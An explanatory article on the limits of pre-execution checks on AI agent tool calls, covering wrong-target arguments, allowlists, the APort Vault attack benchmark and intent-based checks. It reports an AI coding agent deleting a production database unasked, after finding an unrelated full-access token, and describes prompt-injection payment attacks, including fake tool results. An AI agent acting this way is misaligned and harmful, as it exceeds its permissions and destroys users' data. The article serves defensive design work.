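# Limits of pre-execution checks on AI agent actions: wrong targets, disguised commands and delay

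## What a check can see before a tool call runs

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, which are functions that issue payments, query databases, send messages or run commands on a computer. The model generates a tool call, a structured request that names one function and gives its arguments, and ordinary software then runs the function. Until the function runs, the action exists only as data, and a developer can insert a pre-execution check that allows the call, denies it or escalates it, usually to a person. Engineers also call these checks guardrails, policy gates or pre-action authorization.

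Agents need checks because models make mistakes and outsiders can manipulate them, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads (an attack known as prompt injection). A check outside the model can still stop a call after the model has made a mistake or been manipulated. How much it catches depends on the information it receives, which can be very little, as it can be for a refund.

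### One refund, from request to payment

A customer tells an online shop's support agent that the lamp in their last order arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent searches the shop's records, finds order 1082 and generates a call to the function `refund_payment` with four arguments: order 1082, amount 40, currency USD and reason code `damaged_item`.

The call goes first to the framework, the program that runs the model and dispatches its calls. The framework holds the call and passes it to the check. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, such a check is a "hook" that receives the tool's name, the tool's input, the current working directory and other fields. A check that reads only the refund call has the function name and the four arguments, but not the customer's message or the search results that led the model to choose order 1082, unless a developer supplies them.

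If the check allows the call, the framework sends it to the payment system. Google's *Method* page for refunds shows a sample request with a currency code, an amount, an identifier for the refund and a long string of letters and digits that identifies the original payment. A payment system can look up that string to find out who paid, how much, and whether the money has already been refunded. This is called server-side validation, in which the system that carries out the action checks the request against its own records and the authenticated user's rights. The pre-execution check runs before this lookup, so it has the string but not the payment record.

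The tool name and arguments form the call's declared intent, such as refunding $40 on order 1082 for a damaged item. The effect is what happens when the function runs, so the check has to decide before the effect exists. A miss occurs when the check allows a harmful or mistaken call, and a false alarm occurs when it blocks a proper one.

### The Open Agent Passport function

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, sets out one such check in enough detail to follow by hand. The Open Agent Passport (OAP) is a specification for a check that works from fixed rules, with no language model in the decision. Its core is a function:

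authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

- T is the tool call: its name, its parameters and any context that comes with it.
- P is the agent's passport, a signed credential that records who the agent is, what capabilities it has, what limits apply, and an assurance level, which grades how thoroughly someone has verified the identity behind the agent.
- Π is a policy pack, a set of rules for one kind of operation, such as refunds.
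- D is the decision: allow, deny or escalate.
- L is a signed log entry.

Uchibeke sets five requirements for the function. It must always give the same decision for the same inputs, and it must give a decision for every valid input. It must fail closed, meaning it denies the call when the passport is invalid or the policy is missing (a check that fails open would allow it). No call may run without an "allow", and every decision must leave a signed record.

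The paper's sample policy pack for refunds requires three fields (amount, currency and reason code) and an assurance level of at least L2. It also has three rules, each of which denies the call if its condition is true. Suppose the shop's agent holds an active L2 passport with a refund capability, a limit of $100 per transaction, USD as its only currency and a short list of reason codes. The algorithm then handles the lamp refund as follows.

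1. It denies the call if the passport is not active. The shop's passport is active.
2. It denies the call if the passport does not list the capability. The shop's passport lists refunds. The paper's own sample passport covers web fetching, file reading and charging payments, so an agent with that passport would get no further than this step.
3. It looks up the policy pack for the capability and denies the call if there is none. Here it finds the refund pack.
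4. It denies the call if the assurance level is below the pack's minimum. L2 is enough.
5. It evaluates the rules in turn. The amount is under $100, the currency is USD and `damaged_item` is on the list, so no rule applies. A refund of $140 would stop here with the code `oap.limit_exceeded`.
6. It escalates the call if the passport demands approval. The shop's passport does not. Uchibeke specifies this branch, but the reference implementation lacks it, and a developer who wants a person to approve refunds has to build that into the application.
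7. It allows the call and signs the log entry.

Suppose the model misreads its search results and gets one argument wrong, asking for a refund on order 1028, which belongs to another customer. Every step gives the same result as before, and the call goes through. The refund pack doesn't require an order number or have a rule about one, and it lists its fields in JSON Schema, which allows extra fields by default.

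Adding the order number to the required fields would not solve this. OAP rules can compare numbers and test whether a value belongs to a finite list, but they cannot use loops, recursion or external state. These restrictions ensure that evaluation always terminates and help an auditor read the whole policy, typically a pack of three to eight rules. They also prevent a rule from querying the shop's database to find out whose order 1028 is, so someone would have to copy the customer's order numbers into the agent's limits beforehand. Otherwise, because the check is deterministic, it would approve the wrong refund every time.

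### The kinds of rule

OAP's comparisons and lists are only some of the kinds of rule a check can use. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) describes a policy layer for tool calls with the same basic structure, in which one component intercepts the call and another evaluates it. Besides allowing a call, denying it or asking for approval, this layer can transform it, for example by cleaning up an argument. The table applies the main kinds of rule to the shop's agent, with invented values, and gives an example of a mistake that each rule alone would let through.

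| Kind of rule | Example for the shop's agent | A mistake that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | The agent may call `refund_payment` but not `close_account` | A refund that nobody requested |
| Types | The amount must be a number | 400 in place of 40 |
| Numeric ranges | The amount must lie between 0 and 100 | $90 for a $40 lamp |
| Allowlists | The reason code must be on a list | The wrong code from the list |
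| Text patterns | The order number must have four digits | 1028 in place of 1082 |
| Path limits | Receipts must go into the receipts folder | Overwriting another customer's receipt |
| Conditions across fields | A goodwill refund may not exceed $20 | A goodwill refund to the wrong person |
| Call budgets | At most ten refunds a minute | Ten wrong refunds in a minute |

An allowlist is a list of values or operations that the policy permits, with everything else denied. A keyword rule does the opposite, blocking a call when the call's text matches a listed word or pattern. Sigdel and Baral's sample policy has a keyword rule for shell commands, with patterns for deleting the root directory and for formatting a disk. In several of the mistakes in the right-hand column, every rule permits the value, but it isn't the one the user meant. When such a value names a record, recipient, environment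 or amount, it is a wrong-target argument.

Rules can also determine which calls go to a person. Sigdel and Baral add up three weighted risk scores, for the tool, the arguments and the context, and require approval when the sum reaches a threshold. The weights reflect a judgment about which calls are dangerous. A $40 refund to the wrong customer would get the same score as one to the right customer unless something in the context distinguishes them.

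A simulation by Sigdel and Baral gives some evidence of how much each kind of rule contributes. They replayed sequences of tool calls against simulated tools, without a language model, and turned about 20% of the eligible calls into misuse: paths outside the workspace, destructive commands, requests to unapproved domains, and wrong types. Over 225 runs, type checks blocked none of the unsafe actions, either alone or with a list of permitted tools. Constraints on arguments, together with budgets, blocked 59.7%, and adding approvals and redaction of outputs raised this to 68.1%. These rules also reduced the share of tasks that succeeded, from 35.6% with no enforcement (the experiment also simulated tool failures) to 13.3% with argument constraints and budgets, and 6.7% under the strictest policy.

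The zero for type checks is odd because the misuse included wrong types, which a type check is meant to catch, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The direction of the result is still plausible, because destructive calls are usually well-formed calls to tools that the agent legitimately has, and a policy has to inspect the arguments to find them.

### What the check takes for granted

Uchibeke states that OAP's guarantees hold under three assumptions: the framework calls the check before every tool call, the policy engine is deterministic, and nobody has stolen the signing keys. The first assumption deserves the closest attention from anyone who installs a check in someone else's agent.

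OAP has an integration for Claude Code, where a failed hook does not block the tool call by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the script crashes, exceeds its time limit, or has a mistyped path in the settings file, the call continues through the normal permission flow. Exit code 1, the usual Unix signal for failure, does not block the call either, but exit code 2 does. To make failures block the call, a developer has to set `onFailure` to `block`, an option available for command and HTTP hooks. So even if a policy engine's own code fails closed, calls can still go through when the engine never starts. Anthropic suggests testing the setup by deliberately leaving the script missing, asking for a harmless command, and confirming that Claude Code blocks it.

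The policy must also be able to express the harm. Uchibeke describes a rule that OAP can enforce only if a developer combines several policies or extends the rule language. The rule allows a payment if the caller's manager has approved it, the target account is in the same jurisdiction, and the amount is below a 30-day rolling average. In *APort Vault*, a later benchmark of payment agents, Uchibeke (2026) acknowledges that such checks fail when the policy is wrong, a capability is too broad, something can bypass the enforcement point, or no policy decision can express the action.

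*Before the Tool Call* also lists what OAP does not defend against. The broadest exclusion is an action within the agent's authorized scope that has unintended side effects. The refund on order 1028 is an example, since the agent may issue refunds and the amount is within its limit, but the wrong person gets the money. The other exclusions are attacks through content (an email to a permitted address can still contain a lie), a compromised framework, side-channel attacks, and exploits against the operating system's kernel. For kernel exploits, Uchibeke recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a running program can do.

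Version 1.0 also checks each call separately. An agent with a $100 refund limit cannot refund $900 in one call, but it can refund $90 ten times. Uchibeke says the draft of version 1.1 adds rules that keep running totals.

Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, the company that develops and operates the system, and discloses this in the paper. Readers can inspect the algorithm and check the reasoning above without relying on Uchibeke, but claims about how well the product performs need independent replication. The specification's status is also unclear. APort's *Open Agent Passport (OAP) Specification* (2026) is dated 7 March 2026, while the accompanying overview, *Open Agent Passport (OAP) v1.0 (draft)*, has "draft" in its heading and a badge further down that reads "Stable". It is best to treat OAP as a clear worked example of a check, and to confirm its current status before building on it.

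### Three limits that follow

**The arguments do not show whether the target is right.** Whether order 1082 is the correct order depends on what the customer asked for and who placed the order. The call contains neither fact, and the passport and policy pack describe what the agent may do across all customers. A passport that lets an agent refund any order also lets it refund the wrong one. Tighter limits reduce the loss from each mistake but also block more proper refunds.

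**The text of a call does not fix its effect.** *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) provides useful notation for this. For an action a, Req(a) is the set of protected effects that the call requests, as verified by the monitor, and Eff(S, a) is the set that results when the action runs in state S of the system. A monitor can rely on the request only if

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)

so that nothing happens beyond what the call requested. If a new version of `refund_payment` also cancels the customer's warranty, the condition fails, although the call looks the same as it did the day before. The refund on order 1028, by contrast, satisfies the condition perfectly. It does exactly what the call requests, and the request is wrong. A developer who closes the gap between request and effect has therefore done nothing yet about wrong targets.

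With a narrow function such as `refund_payment`, the developer who maintains it can at least try to keep the condition true. This is much harder with general-purpose tools. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an agent may request the same change through a typed function, a shell command, a browser or a database query, so a rule attached to one form misses the others. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) adds that in a shell command, a program's name does not establish which program will run. An earlier statement can change where the computer looks for programs, so that a familiar name starts a different one. An obfuscated command hides its effect, for example by encoding part of the text, so a keyword rule has nothing to match.

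Observing a tool's effects directly helps only in part. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compares a tool's description with its observed behaviour and passes any mismatch to the policy as a fact, which can expose a tool that opens undeclared network connections. But the tool may behave differently in a state where it wasn't observed. Comparing the effect with the declaration after each real run is more direct, but *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026), which uses a method of this kind, acknowledges that the comparison cannot undo an email already sent or a transfer already made.

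**Checking a call before it runs takes time.** The check is synchronous, meaning that the call must wait for its result. The wait is short for OAP's hosted service, where Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds. Most ways of giving a check more information make the agent wait longer, such as looking up the order, asking the customer to confirm, or passing the call to a model judge, which is a language model or classifier that decides whether the call should run.

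The shop's records can change after the check approves a call. The check might correctly approve the agent's refund for order 1082, and an employee might then refund the same order by hand before the agent's call reaches the payment system. The customer would be refunded twice unless the payment system refused the second refund.

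## Find the wrong targets that the rules permit

Arguments with the wrong target, such as order 1028 in the shop's refund, take several forms, and a rule that catches one form can miss another.

### Five kinds of wrong target

The table sorts wrong-target arguments by what is wrong with them. The examples come from the same shop, whose agent now also manages the shop's databases. Developers usually keep at least two copies of such a system: production, which customers use, and staging, which developers use for testing.

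| Kind | What the person wanted | What the call contains | Why the rules pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record of the right type | To refund order 1082 | Order 1028, another customer's | Both are four-digit order numbers |
| Wrong environment | To delete test orders from staging | The production database | The agent may use both databases |
| One identifier in place of another | To refund order 1082 | 4417, the customer's account number | An account number also has four digits |
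| Too wide a scope | To cancel the lamp | All of order 1082 | The order is the right one |
| Wrong amount within the limit | To refund $40 | $90, the total of the order | The limit is $100 |

Order 1028 has the same form as order 1082, so no type check can distinguish them. The account number passes only because the shop writes both order and account numbers with four digits. If the shop added prefixes, as in `ord_1082` and `cus_4417`, a pattern rule could reject an account number in the order field. That change is easy to make, but the rule would still accept order 1028.

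A numeric range limits the size of an error. With a ceiling of $100, the agent can overpay a customer's $40 claim by at most $60.

Allowlists have a similar weakness, which is easier to see in symbols. Let A be the set of values on the list, t the target that the user meant, and x the value in the call. A wrong target passes when

x ∈ A and x ≠ t

The list tests only the first condition. It would catch every wrong target if A contained only t, but t changes with each request. Someone would have to write a new list for every call, which amounts to comparing the argument with what the user asked for.

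The arguments often don't include the environment. A command that deletes test orders can have the same text in staging and production, because a configuration file or credential determines which database it reaches. A check that reads only the text then has no environment value to compare against a list. When the scope is too wide, the identifier is still correct, so rules about identifiers don't catch the error. The developer instead needs a rule about the operation, such as one that lets the agent cancel items but not whole orders.

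### What an allowlist removes

Suppose a company's agent attempts 20,000 payments a month and 0.2% of them, or 40, are addressed to the wrong recipient. If 90% of those 40 are addressed to recipients on the company's allowlist, an allowlist check lets 36 through and blocks 4. The share of completed payments that go to the wrong recipient falls from 0.20% to 0.18%.

The number of errors that pass is N × e × q, where N is the number of payments, e is the error rate and q is the share of wrong recipients that are on the list. The list's value depends almost entirely on q, which depends on the cause of the error. An agent that confuses two suppliers with similar names is picking from the same records used to write the list, so q is close to 1. If an attacker causes the error, q is close to 0 because the attacker wants the money to reach an account the company doesn't know.

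Shorter lists reduce q. Suppose the company has 1,000 suppliers and gives each of its 20 departments a separate list of 50. Each list would then include only 49 of the 999 possible wrong suppliers for a given payment, so if errors were random, about 2 of the 40 would pass. In practice more would probably pass, because suppliers that are easy to confuse, such as two branches of one firm, are likely to serve the same department. The company would also have to maintain 20 lists, and each new supplier would cause a false alarm until somebody added it.

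Uchibeke tested attacks on a payment agent in the APort Vault benchmark. Between March and August 2026, members of the public competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to persuade the agent, which worked at a simulated bank, to send money outside its policy. They wrote 4,371 attacks. Uchibeke then replayed these against 14 models from eight laboratories, both with every payment call running as the model requested and with an OAP check examining each call first. The prompts, settings and tools were otherwise the same. Uchibeke scored the results by checking which payments had gone through, without asking a model to judge them.

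Each attack belongs to one of five policy levels. Level 2 permits three recipients, and Levels 3 and 4 permit one each. All three limit the amount, and Level 4 also requires a code. Level 1 permits any recipient and Level 5 permits no payments, so we can learn little about allowlists from those two levels. Each evaluation in the table below replays one attack against one model, using either the attacker's last message or the whole sequence.

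| Levels 2 to 4 | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Evaluations with a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Evaluations with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Evaluations that paid a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The totals differ because some runs did not finish. On the 68,970 combinations of model, attack and replay method that finished in both conditions, the figures for forbidden recipients were 105 and 0, and the models requested payments about equally often. So the zero did not come from models asking for less. The check denied 187 of the 25,640 payment calls that it evaluated, 148 of them because of the recipient. (A zero in a sample does not establish a rate of zero, and Uchibeke puts the upper bound at 0.38% of attack sessions.)

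In 103 attacks at Level 2, the attacker pasted in a fake result from the bank's `verify_recipient` tool, which appeared to prove that the recipient was genuine. When Uchibeke replayed whole conversations without OAP, these attacks caused 111 of the 113 forbidden payments at that level, across seven of the models. With OAP they caused none, because it checks the recipient against the list of permitted recipients and does not use the conversation. For the same reason, OAP would not detect a call that contained a different permitted recipient from the one requested in the conversation.

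Five of the 14 models paid no forbidden recipient even without the check, but this is weak grounds for choosing one of them and doing without an allowlist. Uchibeke cautions that the contest does not show the most that attackers could do. The models' behaviour at Level 1, where only their own judgment restrained them, also did not predict which of them would pay a forbidden recipient at the stricter levels. All 140 failures came from 24 of the 790 attack sessions, and 67 came from a single session, so one more inventive attacker could change a model's score considerably.

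The benchmark is good evidence for using an allowlist. An allowlist excludes unlisted recipients almost by definition, but Uchibeke also shows that the restriction held against messages from people with a reason to break it, while the agent kept making payments.

Nobody assessed whether those payments were legitimate. All 25,370 evaluations in which a payment succeeded with the check in place began with an attack. Uchibeke states that a recipient's place on the list establishes where the money went, but not that the person asking was entitled to the payment, that the stated purpose was real, or that nobody had manipulated the model. Of the 25,370 evaluations, 24,814 were at Level 4, where the agent is instructed to process documented transfers to the one approved address. Many of the payments may therefore have followed those instructions, but others may have relied on an invented invoice.

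The agent also has little opportunity in this benchmark to confuse one permitted recipient with another. Levels 3 and 4 have a single recipient on the list, so every wrong recipient is off the list and q is zero by design. The mistake is possible only at Level 2, where only 553 evaluations with the check contained a successful payment. The 36 errors in the arithmetic above are therefore almost entirely outside what APort Vault measures. The benchmark also contains no ordinary customer requests, so it can't be used to estimate false alarms.

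Uchibeke's commercial interest in OAP matters here too, because Uchibeke designed, ran and analysed the benchmark alone. Uchibeke has published the evaluations and the scoring code, so anyone can check the counts of 140 and zero. The published data don't include the reasons for each denial, and the contest software remains private. The version tested at Level 4 also required a confirmation code that the published policy does not enforce, so the Level 4 result applies to that stricter version.

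### How agents pick the wrong target without an attacker

Agents also name wrong targets when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 656 simulated cases in fields such as customer service, infrastructure and healthcare. They tested five models, each in two frameworks, and checked whether the agent had established the relevant facts before it acted.

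In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had to turn on diagnostic logging for a service called `admin-api` and then create a task to validate the change. After 17 lookups, it turned on the logging and got back a receipt, the identifier of the new configuration revision. It copied the receipt correctly into its second call but set `reference_id` to `CHG-DIAG-013`, the identifier of the change, instead of the required `admin-api`. The simulator rejected the call, so the logging was on but the validation task had not been created.

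The call used one identifier in place of another, and the field's name probably made that mistake more likely. A "reference" could be the change, the service or the revision, and all three are strings. If the field had been called `service_name` and had accepted only the names of existing services, an ordinary allowlist would have caught the error. A check of the receipt alone would have passed the call, because the receipt was genuine and came from the right action.

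In a second case, an agent using the same model and framework had to submit a bibliography for a review. One lookup returned the right identifier, `cites_filtered_v3`, and another showed that the preconditions for submitting were met. The agent then submitted `cset_filtered_61` instead. The preconditions applied to the submission tool in general, so checking them could not show which bibliography the agent would submit.

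The simulator could reject both calls because whoever wrote each case had specified the expected values in advance. A check on a live system has no such values to compare against. Lin and colleagues selected these cases as clear illustrations, so the cases do not show how often an agent with all the evidence still names the wrong target.

Acting before finishing the required lookups appears to be a more common problem. In cases that called for a single action, agents that acted did so too early 37.0% to 66.9% of the time, depending on the model and framework. When they finished the lookups first, the action succeeded at least 93.2% of the time in nine of the ten model and framework combinations, and 83.3% of the time in the tenth. Acting early counted as a failure even if the target was correct, so the early-action percentages don't measure how often agents chose wrong targets. Still, the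 results suggest that developers would gain more from making agents finish the lookups than from guarding against copying errors.

Lin and colleagues define what an agent needs to have looked up. If R(a) is the set of facts that an action a requires, then

Supported(a) ⟺ every r in R(a) is established before a

Each fact must also concern the right record. If the agent reads that charge C1 was for $49.99, it has not established the amount of charge C2, even if the two amounts are the same. The scoring program enforces this with a ledger that links each fact to the record it came from. In a test, the team substituted evidence about the wrong record 20 times, and the program rejected every attempt.

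The shop could borrow the idea and deny a refund on any order the agent has not opened during the conversation. This rule would stop an agent that opened order 1082 and then typed 1028. It would miss the error if the agent had opened both orders, or had opened the wrong order to begin with.

Models can be better at spotting a wrong argument than at avoiding one. Lin and colleagues gave three of the combinations complete evidence and a proposed call with an invalid argument, and each combination rejected all 24 such calls. On a separate set of 100 cases, the same three combinations recognised valid calls 95% to 99% of the time. When they had to gather the evidence and construct the call themselves, they succeeded in 28% to 52% of the cases. The two tasks differ in several ways, so the gap has no single cause, but it is still a reason to give a check the evidence as well as the call.

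### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on the servers of Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Railway later published its own. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

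1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a string that authorises calls to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole account.
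4. It sent Railway a single call, which contained the operation `volumeDelete` and one argument, the volume's identifier.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.
6. The volume's backups disappeared with it. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

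Press reports differ on how much PocketOS lost, mostly because their information dates from different times. Crane posted his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether recovery was possible, and the early coverage repeated it. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed it. Both men say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* mentions the recovery in one sentence of a long retelling of Crane's post. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all of its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent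 that deleted company's entire database* describes the restoration as apparently complete. PocketOS therefore had a serious outage over a weekend, but the available accounts do not support the claim that it permanently lost three months of data.

The two sides also describe the backups differently. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, but that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. The accounts are compatible, because Railway could reach a recent backup that Crane could not. A team planning for such an event should count only the copies it can restore itself.

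Crane is partly wrong about the token. He says that every Railway token has full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including tokens for a single project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. However, those tokens limit access by project or environment, and PocketOS wanted one that could only change domains.

Leib also gets the date slightly wrong, calling Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday. Crane's post puts it on Friday afternoon, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also dates it to that Friday, 24 April.

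Much of the coverage focused on what Crane called the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it generated a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain an action after the event can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that led to the action. Lin and colleagues similarly caution that a log shows what information an agent had and what it did, but not what the model relied on. Parts of the confession can be checked against other evidence. For example, the agent's log should show whether it looked up the volume before deleting it.

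The published evidence does not show which kind of wrong target this was. The agent may have chosen the wrong environment, using the identifier of a production volume while believing it belonged to staging. Or the scope may have been too wide: the volume existed in both environments, and the agent meant to delete only the staging part but deleted all of it. Railway's design allows the second possibility. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* defines a volume instance as a "volume in a specific environment", and warns that deleting a volume permanently removes all its data. The code in Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* gives a volume instance two identifiers, one for the volume and one for the environment, but the agent's call contained only the volume identifier.

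### Which rules would have stopped the call

The agent sent its request with `curl`, a command-line program for contacting web services. A check would have received a shell command containing Railway's address, the token and the text of the operation. The kinds of rule from the refund example would have handled it as follows.

- **Types, ranges and call budgets** would have passed it. The identifier was valid, the call had no amount, and the agent needed only one call.
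- **A keyword rule** would have blocked it if somebody had thought to list `volumeDelete`, which stood in the command in plain text. Sigdel and Baral's sample patterns for shell commands would not have matched.
- **An allowlist of web addresses** would have blocked it if Railway's API was not on the list. A team that runs its product on Railway might well have added it.
- **An allowlist of volumes**, limited to the ones that staging uses, would have blocked a production volume. If staging and production shared the volume, it would have been on the list.
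- **A condition on the environment**, such as "delete only in staging", had nothing to test, because the call did not include an environment. The check would have had to look up the volume first.
- **An allowlist of operations** would have blocked it without anyone foreseeing this particular mistake, provided that the list left out deletions.
- **Mandatory approval for deletions** would have sent it to a person.

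Requiring approval might not have caught the wrong target. The person would have seen an identifier beginning `3d2c42fb`, which doesn't show that the volume is in production, and might have approved the action as part of the staging task. The approval screen would need to show the volume's name, its environment and the services that depend on it. Crane proposes requiring a person to type the volume's name, in a step that an agent cannot complete by itself.

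PocketOS had rules against destructive actions, but they were instructions in the text the model reads. Crane says the rules the agent quoted afterwards are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and the project's own. Nothing outside the model enforced the rules, so the call ran when the model generated it anyway.

The team could also have kept the token away from the agent, so that Railway would have rejected the deletion command. A rule against reading files outside the project folder might have done this, depending on where the token was stored. A token with narrower permissions would have been more reliable, because it limits the damage however the agent finds it. Railway has since introduced a 48-hour delay for deletions through its API, which would have let Crane undo this one.

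For a team in the same position, an allowlist of operations and a token with narrow permissions are the best places to start, because neither depends on detecting that the agent has chosen the wrong volume. The agent can still make smaller mistakes with the operations it is allowed, such as restarting the wrong service.

These limits are still necessary with a newer model. Alexander Antipov reported on 30 July 2026, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a database after confusing a production environment with a test one. The developer had given it unrestricted permissions, and this time the backups saved only part of the data.

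## Compare each argument with what the user asked for

An allowlist of operations or a narrower token could have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but neither would stop the shop's agent from refunding order 1028 instead of order 1082. To catch that error, a check needs information that is not in the call, such as the shop's records, where the agent found the order number, and the customer's request.

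### Three questions about an argument

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to "Send the Q3 summary to my manager". The manager's address is manager@company.com, but the assistant picks legal-team@company.com from the company directory and puts it in the tool call. This example comes from *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026), which introduces a check called IntentFlow. A developer can ask three questions about the recipient.

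1. Does the target exist? Yes, the legal team has a working mailbox.
2. Did the value come from a trusted source? Yes, the company maintains the directory, and no attacker has altered it.
3. Did the user authorize this value for this action? No, the employee asked for the manager.

Ameur and colleagues call such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized". It can come from an outdated directory or an old e-mail thread, with no attack involved. Other recipients give other combinations of answers:

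| Recipient in the call | Exists? | Trusted source? | Authorized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| manager@company.com, from the directory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| legal-team@company.com, from the directory | Yes | Yes | No |
| attacker@evil.io, from a web page | Yes | No | No |
| manger@company.com, mistyped by the agent | No | No | No |

The last column gives the right decision in every row, but someone or something has to interpret the request to fill it in, and that interpretation can be wrong. The first two columns are still useful because a check can fill them in from records.

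If a call has several recipients, the check needs to compare each one with the user's request. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that happen without an attack, includes a case where a user asked an agent to send meeting notes to Alice and the agent also sent them to an external client. A check that only confirmed that Alice was a recipient would allow that call.

### Look up whether the target exists

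Coding agents often refer to files and program modules that are not there. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. In 43.9% of the runs, the agent made at least one call that referred to something missing or broke a tool's own rules. Wrong files and paths accounted for 43% of these calls, and missing Python modules or names within modules for another 42%.

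Their tool, StateMirror, works out what a call takes for granted and tests it before the call runs. Let φ(a) be the set of conditions that an action a assumes, and s the current state of the workspace. The call is faulty when

{p ∈ φ(a) : p is false in s} ≠ ∅

One condition for running `python reproduce.py` in the folder `/repo` is that `/repo/reproduce.py` exists. StateMirror checks for the file with a read-only probe and returns a warning if the file is missing. If StateMirror cannot tell whether a condition holds, it lets the call through. This is reasonable here because a command that needs a missing file will usually just fail.

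Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions that human annotators had labelled. It flagged 1,011 of the 1,401 faulty ones (72%) and wrongly flagged 64 of the other 1,107. Faulty calls made up more than half of this test set but only about 8% of the calls in the recorded runs, so the test does not measure how often a warning would be right in ordinary use. A better guide is a live trial of 3,829 actions, in which StateMirror gave 50 warnings and 46 of the flagged calls then failed.

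StateMirror's main benefit is saving time. In 79 tasks where it found a faulty call, blocking the call and returning the warning reduced the agent's working time by 15.8%. The agent solved 48 of the tasks with or without the intervention.

The shop could use the same kind of probe to look up an order number before a refund. How many wrong numbers this would catch depends on how the shop numbers its orders. If it has used half of all four-digit numbers, a random wrong number belongs to a real order half the time. With long random identifiers, almost every typing error would match no order. Neither scheme helps when the agent copies the wrong number from its own search results, because that order exists, as did the volume in the PocketOS deletion.

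### Trace the value to its source

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, notes that a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from untrusted or wrongly generated values. An argument's provenance is the record of where it came from.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives an example in which a proper payment differs from a fraudulent one only in where the recipient's details came from. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. Another document, planted by an attacker, contains an instruction to use a different account. Both calls would use the same tool and the same amount, so the check has to trace which document supplied the recipient.

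ToolFence attaches one of three rules to each argument: the value must match the user's request or a trusted record, the value must come from a specified field in a specified tool's output, or the agent may choose the value freely. If the specified tool has not run yet, ToolFence denies the call.

Provenance rules work well against planted values but not against wrong values from trusted sources, such as the legal team's address. Suppose a rule requires the recipient to come from a directory search, and the search returns both the manager's address and the legal team's. Either would satisfy the rule because both appear in the right tool's output. Ameur and colleagues tested a provenance-only check on 50 calls whose wrong values came from trusted material, and it allowed all 50.

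### How IntentFlow compares a value with the request

IntentFlow sits between the agent and its tools. It handles a call in six steps.

1. A language model, `gpt-4o-mini`, reads the request and writes an intent contract, a structured list of what the user authorized. The contract names the action and the expected recipient, file path, participants and so on. A directory written by hand converts phrases such as "my manager" into addresses.
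2. IntentFlow looks up the role of each argument in a table supplied by the developer. A recipient, attachment, file path, list of participants or database address is "authority-bearing", because changing it can change whom or what the call reaches. The subject and body of an e-mail are content.
3. It normalizes each value, so that invisible characters or look-alike letters cannot disguise one address as another, and traces the value to its source.
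4. It compares each authority-bearing value with the contract. The value must equal the one in the contract or appear word for word in the request.
5. It returns the most restrictive verdict that any argument received: block, ask the user to confirm, rewrite part of the content, or allow.
6. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the approved call and recomputes it just before the tool runs. If anything has changed in between, the call does not run.

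Steps 3 and 4 implement the definition of a safe argument. For a value v, an argument a, an intent contract I and a provenance policy P,

Safe(v, a) ⟺ IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I) and ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)

In the e-mail example, the contract contains manager@company.com. The legal team's address neither matches it nor appears in the request, so the first condition fails. One version of IntentFlow, IF-Hardened, then blocks the call. Another, IF-Confirm, prompts the user about many such mismatches.

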